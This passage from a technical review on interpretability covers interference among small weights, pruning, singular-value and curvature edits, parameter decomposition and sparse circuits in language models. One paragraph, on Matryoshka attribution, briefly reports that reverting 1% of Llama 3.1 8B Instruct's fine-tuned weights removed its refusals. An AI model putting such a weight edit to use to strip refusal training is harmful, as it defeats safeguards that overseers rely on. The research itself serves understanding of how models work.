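Like the pruning method Wanda, this measure multiplies the weight by the size of its input. The extra factor, pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), is near zero when the model gives the token a probability near 0 or 1. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.08. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045, which is almost 18,000 times lower even though the weight is three times larger.

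Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the predictions, but the change could be for the worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when someone removes the weight. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and its unit is the nat. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss.) For a weight that leads straight to logit j, removal changes the loss by

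log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · [1 if j is the right token, otherwise 0]

Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token, which then has a probability of 20%. Without the weight, the probability would be about 8%. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86 nats if the token is the right answer and lowers it by 0.14 nats if it is not. The weight therefore helps on average if the token is right in more than about 13.5% of such cases.

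Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and their average helpfulness is usually close to zero, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether it is positive or negative. Helpfulness also takes a lot of computation to measure for many weights that don't feed directly into a logit, so Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness for every weight but estimated overall helpfulness from samples.

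### What follows "IN"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. Given the word up to "IN", it correctly predicts "E", although none of the three routes to the output gives "E" its highest score. The current token and its position give the highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the neurons to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three routes score fairly high.

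The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. In the formula for helpfulness, the first term is therefore always negative and the second is always zero, so removing the weight can only lower the loss. Turner and colleagues attribute the weight's size to the shared residual stream, because nothing in training would have made this weight large if each virtual weight could have been set separately.

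Other routes push "utions" down so far that the weight hardly affects the output. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The possible harm is small too. Removing a weight to a token that is never right lowers the loss by at most −log(1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the token's probability. If pⱼ is one in a million, that is about a millionth of a nat.

When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the weight to "T" came first and the weight to "E" second. Both letters are plausible continuations of "IN" in capitals, and "T" follows it more often than "E" does. The direct weight from "IN" to "E" is smaller than the one to "utions", but it improves the model's predictions far more.

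The example doesn't depend on the transcoder, because the direct route from one token to the next involves only tokens. So an error in identifying features can't explain it.

### When the largest weights mislead

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its usefulness. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the Chinese full stop and pieces of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights lead to tokens such as " European". These large weights are also helpful, and ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size gives almost the same result.

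Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights lead to Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves them down, but some of the feature's most harmful weights are effective enough to rank among the helpful ones.

In a third case, a small weight was important. The feature responds strongly to line breaks in blocks of code declarations, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. Each position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Even the largest remaining effect is only about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. Reading only the largest weights could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the feature tracks position.

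The feature's main signal comes through attention from earlier code such as "public" and ");". Line breaks and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this signal, but the other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct weights to the feature, so they need much more of the signal before the feature activates. The line break has a weak positive weight that ranks low by size, but it is among the feature's most effective inputs.

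### How much of the tail helps

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random among the 4,096 tokens.

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 1.1% |
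| 85% | 0.070 | 7.3% |

Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones did much more damage at every level. The only exception was the family of negative weights from features to logits, where effectiveness had no such clear advantage. Even removing weights by effectiveness made the model much worse once only 1% of them remained, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer.

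To test whether the removed weights were mostly noise, Turner and colleagues drew a random sample of 7,765 weights and measured how much each one helped over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% helped, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% did harm.

About 2.43% of all weights held 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% held 99%. The last 1% was spread over the remaining helpful weights, which make up about a third of all weights, or some 113 million in the expanded model.

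The pruning results fit this pattern. Removing the least effective 85% of the virtual weights raises the loss by 0.07 nats, about 1.4% of the 4.94 nats by which the model beats random guessing. The increase is small even though nearly half of the virtual weights are helpful, because the many helpful ones that were pruned each help very little.

These weights contribute little to the loss, but they are not necessarily small. A second sample of 1,111 weights, chosen to include more of the most and least effective ones, had helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes. The most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking the weights by size did not separate helpful from harmful ones as consistently.

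Harmful weights were nearly as common as helpful ones, but their effects were much smaller. In the random sample, the total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Scaling the harm up from 7,765 weights to 331 million gives about 0.5 nats, which would be substantial. That figure is very rough, because many of the measured effects are indistinguishable from zero and random errors inflate the total. It also assumes that the effects of removing weights one at a time can be added together.

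Even the 47.6% figure partly reflects measurement error, since a useless weight will appear slightly helpful about half the time. When Turner and colleagues counted only the weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent were still helpful. But with a billion tokens, an effect can be statistically significant and still negligible. If the model's improvement over guessing were divided equally among its virtual weights, each would contribute only 0.000000015 nats.

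Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave a model sparse enough to understand. After removing it, they still had tens of millions of helpful weights for a single layer, and they suspect that a better way of scoring weights would not change that number much. They think it is more promising to look for different units in which the same computation needs fewer connections.

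### From virtual weights to stored ones

The 30% of virtual weights that remain are about 99 million numbers, 34 times as many as the original transformer stores, so the result does not mean that someone could delete 70% of the original's parameters. Nor can anyone delete a single virtual weight from the original transformer, because the stored parameters that determine it also determine many others.

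For example, one stored weight in the matrix that produces the logits connects one residual dimension to one possible next token. It contributes to 29,696 virtual weights to that token, which come from all 5,120 inputs directly, all 4,096 features, and all 5,120 inputs through each of the four heads. If helpful and harmful weights are as mixed among these as in the sample, changing the stored weight would affect thousands of each. Whether a small stored weight is worth keeping therefore depends on the combined effect on all of them, which Turner and colleagues did not measure.

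Scoring virtual weights one at a time also misses their interactions, as Le Cun and colleagues' saliency measure did. In the line-break example, a position's direct effect and its effect through attention nearly cancel. Removing both would change little, but removing only one could change the output enough to make that one look useful.

*Matryoshka attribution* points out that a complete causal account of n parts would require testing all 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for just 20 weights. The pruning experiment avoids part of this problem by removing many weights together, but it tests only the combinations chosen using the effectiveness ranking.

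The average loss may also hide rare skills, as test scores do for pruned models. A weight that lowers the loss by one nat on one token in 100 million has a helpfulness of 0.00000001, which is less than an equal share.

The model trained on about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights, but probably not all of them, since interference persisted in the toy networks that Olah and colleagues trained for longer. Some of the transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too, so a weight that looks harmful on average could include a useful relation.

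Because the model has only one layer, it also can't show how interference builds up or cancels across layers. In a deeper model, later layers might correct an earlier layer's errors, or an error might push a feature over its threshold and so affect later layers.

### Unused connections in larger models

Before the study of the tiny model, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had found signs of interference in larger ones. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of several later layers. The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is the dot product of what s writes before t's layer and what t reads:

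Vₛₜ = (sum of s's output vectors for the layers in between) · (t's input vector)

In an 18-layer research model, one feature leads the model to name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. Among features that were active on simple addition problems, however, most of the virtual weights made sense. For instance, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features for sums ending in 5. Virtual weights seem much easier to interpret when they connect features that the model uses together.

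They then took 1,000 features that were active on addition problems and checked all their connections against about 150 million tokens. They called a connection unused if its two features were never active together. In many of the weight ranges near zero, fewer than 10% of the connections were ever used. But a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, were unused.

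An unused positive weight, whatever its size, has no direct effect on any text in the sample. This is stronger evidence than a successful pruning test that the weight does nothing. Ameisen and colleagues still call it suggestive of interference rather than proof, because the sample may have missed texts where the connection matters.

That is a serious possibility for rare features. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features were active on each token. If all features were equally common and independent, a given pair would be active together about once in 13 billion tokens. Most pairs would therefore never be active together in a sample of 150 million tokens, even if a few of them had an important connection. This is only a rough guide, because real features vary in how common they are and often occur together.

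Negative weights are even harder to judge. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the connection looks unused even though it is working.

Ameisen and colleagues' conclusion about unused weights concerns the 18-layer research model. Turner and colleagues later attributed the observation to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model that *Circuit Tracing* also studied. The appendix that reports the measurement supports attributing it to the research model, so it is safer not to count the finding as direct evidence about Haiku.

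### Correcting for how often features meet

*Circuit Tracing* also offers two ways to reduce interference by taking into account which features are active together. Expected residual attribution, or ERA, multiplies the virtual weight from feature i to feature j by the average activation of i, counting only tokens where j is active:

ERA = E[aᵢ · (1 if aⱼ is above 0, otherwise 0)] · Vᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two features' activations, and the average runs over all tokens, with zero for those where j is inactive. Target-weighted ERA, or TWERA, gives more importance to tokens where j is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic:

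TWERA = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) · Vᵢⱼ

A virtual weight of 2 between features that are never active together has a TWERA of zero, while a weight of 0.05 has a TWERA of 0.5 if the source's weighted average activation is 10. For the feature that names games, ranking connections by TWERA removed many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, including one to a feature about ultimate frisbee.

Many extremely small virtual weights also received high TWERA scores. Some of these could be important connections that a search for large weights would miss, but a high score alone doesn't show this, because two features that often occur together will score highly even if the weight between them is tiny and has little effect. Ameisen and colleagues took the high scores as a sign that TWERA depends heavily on how often features occur together and does more than remove large interference weights. *Circuit Insights*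 (2025) adds that the scores depend on the texts used to compute them, which makes TWERA less reliable as a description of the weights alone.

Both measures also score a negative weight as zero if it always keeps its target inactive. Effectiveness handles this case better because, for a weight that leads to a feature, Turner and colleagues calculated the feature's activation without the weight. A feature that the weight had kept inactive could then become active. Otherwise, they found that effectiveness and expected attribution gave quite similar results.

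### Evidence from current models

Effectiveness and helpfulness are hard to compute for the largest models, and nobody appears to have published a similar survey of helpfulness for one. Existing studies of larger models test other units or use measures that are easier to compute.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2026) tested whether TWERA helps predict what a feature does. Two of the features they examined seemed to represent the colour green. One had strong TWERA connections to features for numerical colour codes, while the other was connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". Inhibiting only the second changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Inhibiting the first changed its answer to a question about green's numerical code.

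They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to predict which feature in each group would change an answer when inhibited. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only texts that activated each feature. Adding a list of the features with the strongest TWERA connections improved the score to 0.381. The connections appear to contain some information about causes, but the gain is modest and the test was small. The test also did not include a list ranked by the size of the virtual weights, so we can't tell how much correcting for co-occurrence helped.

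*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) looked for the part of a model's computational graph that best approximates its full output. In various language models, a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the most probable part of the output distribution. This resembles the tiny model, where a small share of the connections accounts for most of what the model does. But a model can have few important nodes and still need many small weights between them.

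*Matryoshka attribution* studied the stored weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that learned to follow instructions and refuse some requests through further training. It learned which weights mattered by testing many of them together. Returning 1% of the weights to their values before this further training removed the refusals while maintaining the model's other capabilities. A small share of the changes can therefore control one behaviour in a large model. The result does not show that the selected weights were large, or that the other 99% of the changes did nothing for the model's other behaviours.

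## Is the structure easier to see in units other than single weights?

Describing a network in other units might take far fewer connections than the tens of millions that Turner and colleagues were left with. Part of the long tail may come from describing a matrix entry by entry. The spread connection in the earlier example shifts 16.8 million weights by about 0.001 each, but two directions and a strength, 8,193 numbers in all, describe it completely.

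### Factors

Voss and colleagues had tried something similar in *Visualizing Weights*, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns, or factors, that cannot cancel each other. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that detect fine texture on one side of an image patch and coarse texture on the other. The weights of six of these neurons reduced largely to two factors, one for fine texture and one for coarse, combined in different arrangements. Each factor is a mixture of neurons from an earlier layer. The five neurons listed for coarse texture have strengths between 0.34 and 0.44, so none stands out.

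A very small number of factors often explained much of the variance in the weights. But variance is a sum of squares, so a small unexplained share can still have a noticeable effect, just as 7% of the summed squares can change a neuron's sum by 27%.

Voss and colleagues also saw three drawbacks to factors. First, a factor can be polysemantic, as in a boundary detector where one factor contains detectors for both fine-to-coarse and coarse-to-fine changes. Second, the network applies its activation functions to neurons, not factors, which makes the analysis messier. Third, each neuron has its own factors, so it is hard to combine the accounts of many neurons into one picture.

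### Small singular values

Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into patterns, but it works for any matrix and is exact:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the input and each u is a direction in the output. The v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The matrix turns an input along v into an output along u, scaled by the singular value σ. Researchers order the components from the largest singular value to the smallest and often drop the last ones.

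Small singular values and small weights are different things. The weight in row p and column q is the sum, over all components, of σ times coordinate p of u times coordinate q of v. A component with a large singular value can therefore consist entirely of tiny contributions, as the spread connection does, and one with a small singular value can form part of the largest weights in the matrix. Dropping a component changes almost every weight slightly and usually sets none of them to zero. Rotating the residual stream changes the individual weights but not the singular values.

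In a square matrix of independent random weights, the smaller half of the singular values account for about 11% of the summed squares, and the smallest tenth account for less than 0.1%. Under the earlier assumptions about inputs, dropping the smaller half changes the outputs by about 33%.

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that dropping small singular values can improve a language model's answers. Their method, LASER, keeps only the largest components of one matrix in one layer. They tried many combinations of matrix, layer and number of components, chose the best one on a fifth of the questions, and tested it on the rest. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, improved from 13.1% to 24.0% on CounterFact, a set of factual questions. Llama 2 7B improved only from 35.6% to 37.6%, and GPT-J did not improve on HotPotQA, which asks for longer answers. The gains came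 mostly from late feed-forward layers, and the same operation reduced performance in early ones.

Most of the facts that GPT-J recovered were rare in its training data. For questions that it answered correctly only after LASER, Sharma and colleagues also tried keeping only the small components. The model then gave either a common word such as "the" or a wrong answer of the right kind, so the small components had harmed its answers to these questions. But removing them also raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to as much as 5.0, which means they helped slightly with ordinary text.

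### Testing for noise

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, used random matrix theory to test which singular values a network has learned. Suppose a matrix has m rows and n columns, where n is at least m, and its entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, almost all its singular values lie between

s√n · (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n · (1 + √(m/n))

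For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with s = 1/64, these limits are 0 and 2. With only 1,024 rows, they are 0.5 and 1.5. Networks start training with random weights, so a singular value outside the limits is a sign of learning. In a square matrix, only large values can fall outside, because the lower limit is 0, but in a matrix with unequal sides, such as those in feed-forward layers, small values can too.

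Staats and colleagues applied the test to BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. Query matrices departed clearly from the random pattern, while attention output matrices stayed close to it. One of BERT's feed-forward matrices had outliers among both its largest and its smallest singular values. The input directions of both groups matched directions in which the layer's inputs tend to vary, and those of the singular values in between matched much less well.

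They then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from every Pythia matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. This may be because the input varies so much along some directions with small singular values that a sizeable signal remains even after the matrix shrinks it heavily. Wanda multiplies each weight by the size of its input for the same reason.

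This seems to contradict LASER, and earlier work by Hsu and colleagues (2022) had also found small singular values essential. Staats and colleagues propose that the results disagree because small singular values become important only after fine-tuning. When they removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned the model on yes-or-no questions, its accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. When they fine-tuned it first, removing them sharply lowered its accuracy.

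That conclusion is too strong. Fine-tuning after the removal gave the remaining components a chance to compensate, as retraining does after pruning, while the other version of the experiment had no fine-tuning. Their own Pythia model also got worse when the components were removed without fine-tuning. A better explanation seems to be that the two groups measured different things. Sharma and colleagues altered one matrix, chosen because changing it improved certain answers, and even then the model became slightly worse at predicting text.

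A singular value inside the random limits isn't necessarily noise either. In the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a connection produces an outlier only if its strength is above 1. A connection of strength 0.9 would produce none, even though it would be almost 60 times larger than the noise along its own two directions.

A network can depend on weights that were never trained. Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of an image classifier at their random starting values and trained the rest. This network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for one trained in full. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers of each network. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with random layers fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to use the details of the random weights, so those weights can't be removed without retraining the network,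 even though they have no learned structure to explain.

### Directions to which the loss is sensitive

Singular values depend on the matrix alone, while Le Cun and colleagues' saliency also takes into account how sharply the error curves as a weight changes. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2025) applies the same idea to directions in weight space instead of single weights.

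They approximate the curvature for each matrix with two smaller matrices. A holds the average product of every pair of inputs, and G holds the average product of every pair of gradients at the outputs. If the vectors vⱼ are the eigenvectors of A (its natural axes), with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the uᵢ are those of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ, then

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature along uᵢvⱼᵀ is λᵢμⱼ. It is high when the inputs are often large along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to changes along uᵢ.

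Merullo and colleagues edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. They kept the highest-curvature components, enough to account for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. This raised perplexity by 20%, from 19.0 to 22.8, but affected some abilities far more than others.

| Ability | Share of original performance left |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
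| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The gap between questions with and without a source text resembles the one Jin and colleagues found for pruning. The damage to arithmetic was more specific than one might expect. On one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

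Memorised text depends on directions with low average curvature, even though a slight change to the weights can easily spoil an exact recitation. The curvature for any single text is high, but each text is sensitive to different directions, so averaging over many texts gives a low value. Suppose each of 10,000 texts has a curvature of 100 along its own direction. The average along each of these directions is only 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text has an average of 1. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts rarely used structure near the bottom, as ranking by average helpfulness does.

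The results for rare facts fit this explanation. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, accuracy improved most on rare facts. But Sharma and colleagues chose edits that improved answers, while Merullo and colleagues chose theirs to suppress recitation. The two methods also delete different things, since a direction with low curvature doesn't necessarily have a small singular value.

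The two kinds of direction worked about equally well for suppressing memorised text. At similar perplexity, the curvature edit reduced exact recitation of training text from 99.9% to 3.4%, and dropping small singular values reduced it to 3.0%. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels. Both edits cut the share of these wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but it gave the true label for 66.5% of the images after the curvature edit and 58.9% after dropping small singular values.

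The ranking by curvature also leaves out how much of the matrix lies along each direction. By Le Cun and colleagues' formula, deleting one coefficient raises the loss by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², so removing a direction with low curvature and a large coefficient could still raise the loss substantially. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions might contain precise, sophisticated structure as well as memorised items. Their edit shows which abilities depend on these directions, but not how the directions produce them.

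### Writing the weights as a sum of mechanisms

Singular vectors are at right angles to each other, as are the eigenvectors in the curvature method, so neither set can have more vectors than the space has dimensions. Features in superposition outnumber the dimensions, so neither set can give each feature its own direction. Parameter decomposition does not have this restriction.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. It favours components that are simple and rarely needed, because it aims for the shortest description of the network's behaviour on each input. Attribution methods estimate which components the network uses on each input. Each component contains as many numbers as the network has parameters,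 so 10,000 components for a model with 67 million parameters would take 670 billion numbers.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, the next version, saved most of this memory by splitting each matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A rank-one matrix reads a single input direction and writes a single output direction, like one component of a singular value decomposition. This version weakened the subcomponents by random amounts to find out which ones each input needed. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then added an adversary and applied the method to a complete small language model. They write each matrix as

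W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where c numbers the subcomponents and Δ is the part that they fail to cover. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. A separate network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each position in a text. During training, the subcomponent's strength can take any value m between g and 1:

W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

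A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to keep its full strength. If its importance is 0, weakening or removing it should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The training objective combines five penalties, each with its own multiplier:

total = random error + adversarial error + importance + frequency + remainder

The first penalty measures how far the output probabilities move when m is random, and the second measures how far they move when an adversary chooses m to move them as far as possible. The third keeps the importances low, so that few subcomponents count as necessary. The fourth discourages subcomponents that are necessary for many inputs, because such a subcomponent may combine several mechanisms. The last keeps Δ small.

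Two subcomponents can look unimportant only because their effects cancel. The adversary would remove just one of them, so the method must count both as important.

### How many subcomponents the language model needs

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of its matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters. The decomposition had 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 had more than negligible average importance. Processing each position in a text required an average of 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%.

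A subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to write down in an attention matrix and 3,840 in a feed-forward matrix. The 205 subcomponents needed for the prediction at one position therefore take 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or about 1% to 3% of the 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. But describing the whole network takes all 9,972 subcomponents, or 15 to 38 million numbers, which is in the same range as the original number of weights.

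The table shows how well different selections of subcomponents, all without Δ, predict new text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
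| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises perplexity by about 26%, which leaves the model no better at predicting text than the original was after an eighth of its training. The subcomponents that the method treats as unimportant therefore still improve predictions together. The same difficulty arose with the virtual weights, where a small share accounted for most of the effect and a very long tail accounted for the rest.

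The supposedly unimportant subcomponents can also do a lot of harm in the wrong combination. An adversarial search for such combinations moved the output by an average of 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 25 nats after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable. Still, the result means that these subcomponents are unimportant under mild disturbances, but not under every possible one.

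Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. In the second attention layer, one responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to the word "it". Most subcomponents of the query and key matrices span several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would show only parts of them.

Some evidence also suggests that the number of subcomponents reflects the network and not just the method's settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed about the same. By contrast, a larger transcoder dictionary tends to split one feature into several narrower ones. The decomposition also needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same loss when each method had its usual training objective, but not when they matched the objectives.

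### Rotating a matrix before pruning it

A rotation can turn many small weights into a few large ones without changing what a transformer computes, so the number of weights you can safely delete depends on the axes used to write them. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two uncorrelated inputs of equal size. Deleting the smaller weight removes 36% of the sum of the squared weights. After a suitable rotation, the weights are 0 and 1, and deleting the smaller one removes nothing. In a real layer, thousands of neurons read from the same vector and must share one rotation, so that rotation cannot suit all of them equally well.

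*DenoiseRotator* (2025) applies this idea by using a rotation to concentrate importance in fewer weights before pruning. When Wanda removed half the weights of LLaMA-30B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 5.24 without the rotation and 4.82 with it. Average accuracy on five tasks was nearly the same, at 72.5% and 72.4%, while the dense model scored 74.5%.

*DenoiseRotator* gives the dense model's perplexity as 4.10, while Sun and colleagues give it as 4.77. Deleting half the weights raises perplexity, and the rotation prevents a little over a third of that increase if measured from the first figure, or about nine tenths if measured from the second. In either case, some of the damage came from the choice of axes rather than from the network's need for so many numbers.

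### Two sparse matrices in place of a dense one

Singular vectors and Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents usually involve every input and output of a matrix, so even a single unit has thousands of connections. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead approximate a dense matrix W by the product of two sparse ones, A and B. They choose A and B to minimise

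E‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

Here h is an input to the matrix, and E is the average over sample text. Between the two sparse matrices is a set of intermediate units, each of which takes some of the inputs and contributes to some of the outputs. The method needs very little sample text, and can work with none by minimising the difference between the weights themselves.

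The version without sample text approximated a feed-forward matrix of GPT-2 Small with a relative error of 37%, using a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original. Magnitude pruning at the same density would give an error of about 53% for normally distributed weights. Two sparse factors can therefore approximate a matrix considerably better than its largest quarter of weights can. The version that used sample text had a larger weight error, 42%, but predicted text better when few entries remained. As with pruning, the matrix with the smallest weight error does not always best preserve the original's behaviour.

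Yan and colleagues then looked for the intermediate units behind four narrow tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun. They replaced a single feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 Small and in several Qwen models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, and kept only the units that mattered most for each task. Their units needed fewer connections than transcoder features or a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents. The original subcomponents did not reproduce the matrix well enough in this test for a fair comparison.

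Exact factorisations with dense vectors, including singular value decomposition, also needed more connections for the same performance, partly because every dense unit in the GPT-2 matrix has 3,840 connections. GPT-2 Small's 12 matrices of this type yielded 9,208 sparse units, or about 767 per matrix. If the sparse units together keep half as many entries as the original matrix, each has roughly 1,500 connections, which is still far too many for a person to read one by one.

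Errors also accumulate when a whole network is built from such approximations. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small with factors that had 68% fewer nonzero weights in total. The loss was 3.90, and further training of the remaining entries lowered it to 3.44. The lower loss shows how well this sparse arrangement can perform after training, but the trained factors no longer just describe the original weights.

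Some units were easy to interpret. Yan and colleagues inspected six units in a task that requires a number greater than a given one, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. But units in the first feed-forward matrix often interacted through the activation function, and the researchers warn against treating every unit as independent or as having one meaning.

### A few hundred neurons

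Sometimes a network's own neurons are a good enough unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the feed-forward neurons by a gradient-based score on 300 pairs of sentences, and tested the ranking on 40 other pairs.

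They kept the highest-ranked neurons and held each of the others at its average activation. With about 200 neurons kept, the model's output favoured the correct verb form almost as strongly as before. Holding those 200 at their averages instead removed nearly all of this tendency. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons were enough to control the behaviour. The circuits were about as small as those made from the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to break activations down into features.

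The choice of axes also affected circuit size. Circuits made from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs, whose axes are arbitrary.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many weights. Each neuron in this model has 12,288, so 200 neurons have about 2.5 million. The attention layers, which have to carry information about the subject to the verb's position, also kept all their weights and worked normally. Arora and colleagues didn't remove the other neurons either, but held each one at its average activation. A neuron with an average activation of 2 therefore still contributed 2 times each of its output weights.

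The test also measured only the difference between two verb forms, so it would miss any change that raised or lowered both equally. And it did not show where the selected neurons get their input. A neuron could respond to a plural subject through a few large weights or through thousands of small ones that add up, and the circuit would include it either way.

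## Do networks trained to be sparse show how dense ones compute?

A neuron in a very sparse network can't get its input from thousands of small weights, because nearly all of its weights are exactly zero. Voss and colleagues therefore saw some hope in studying sparse networks, although they called it speculative whether the results would carry over to dense ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training language models with very few nonzero weights.

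Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and all learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping the same share in every matrix. That share starts at 100% and typically falls over the first half of training, to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. The method also limits activations so that about a quarter are nonzero wherever a layer reads, processes or writes information.

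This amounts to magnitude pruning after every training step. Other weights can adapt to each removal, so the finished network never depends on a tail of small weights. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, but usually only if a single step makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that was kept.

### What sparsity costs

When Gao and colleagues made a model sparser without changing its size, it predicted text less well, but its circuits for individual tasks became smaller. When they made the model wider without adding nonzero weights, it predicted text better and its circuits became smaller. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger, possibly because the model learned more skills with the same number of weights.

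A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation than a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the gap comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the units that process dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other units, and scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the faster units. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models of this kind will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem that the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes as unsolved.

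The difficulty of training sparse networks suggests that having many weights available makes learning much easier, but it doesn't show what the small weights do in a trained dense network.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it.

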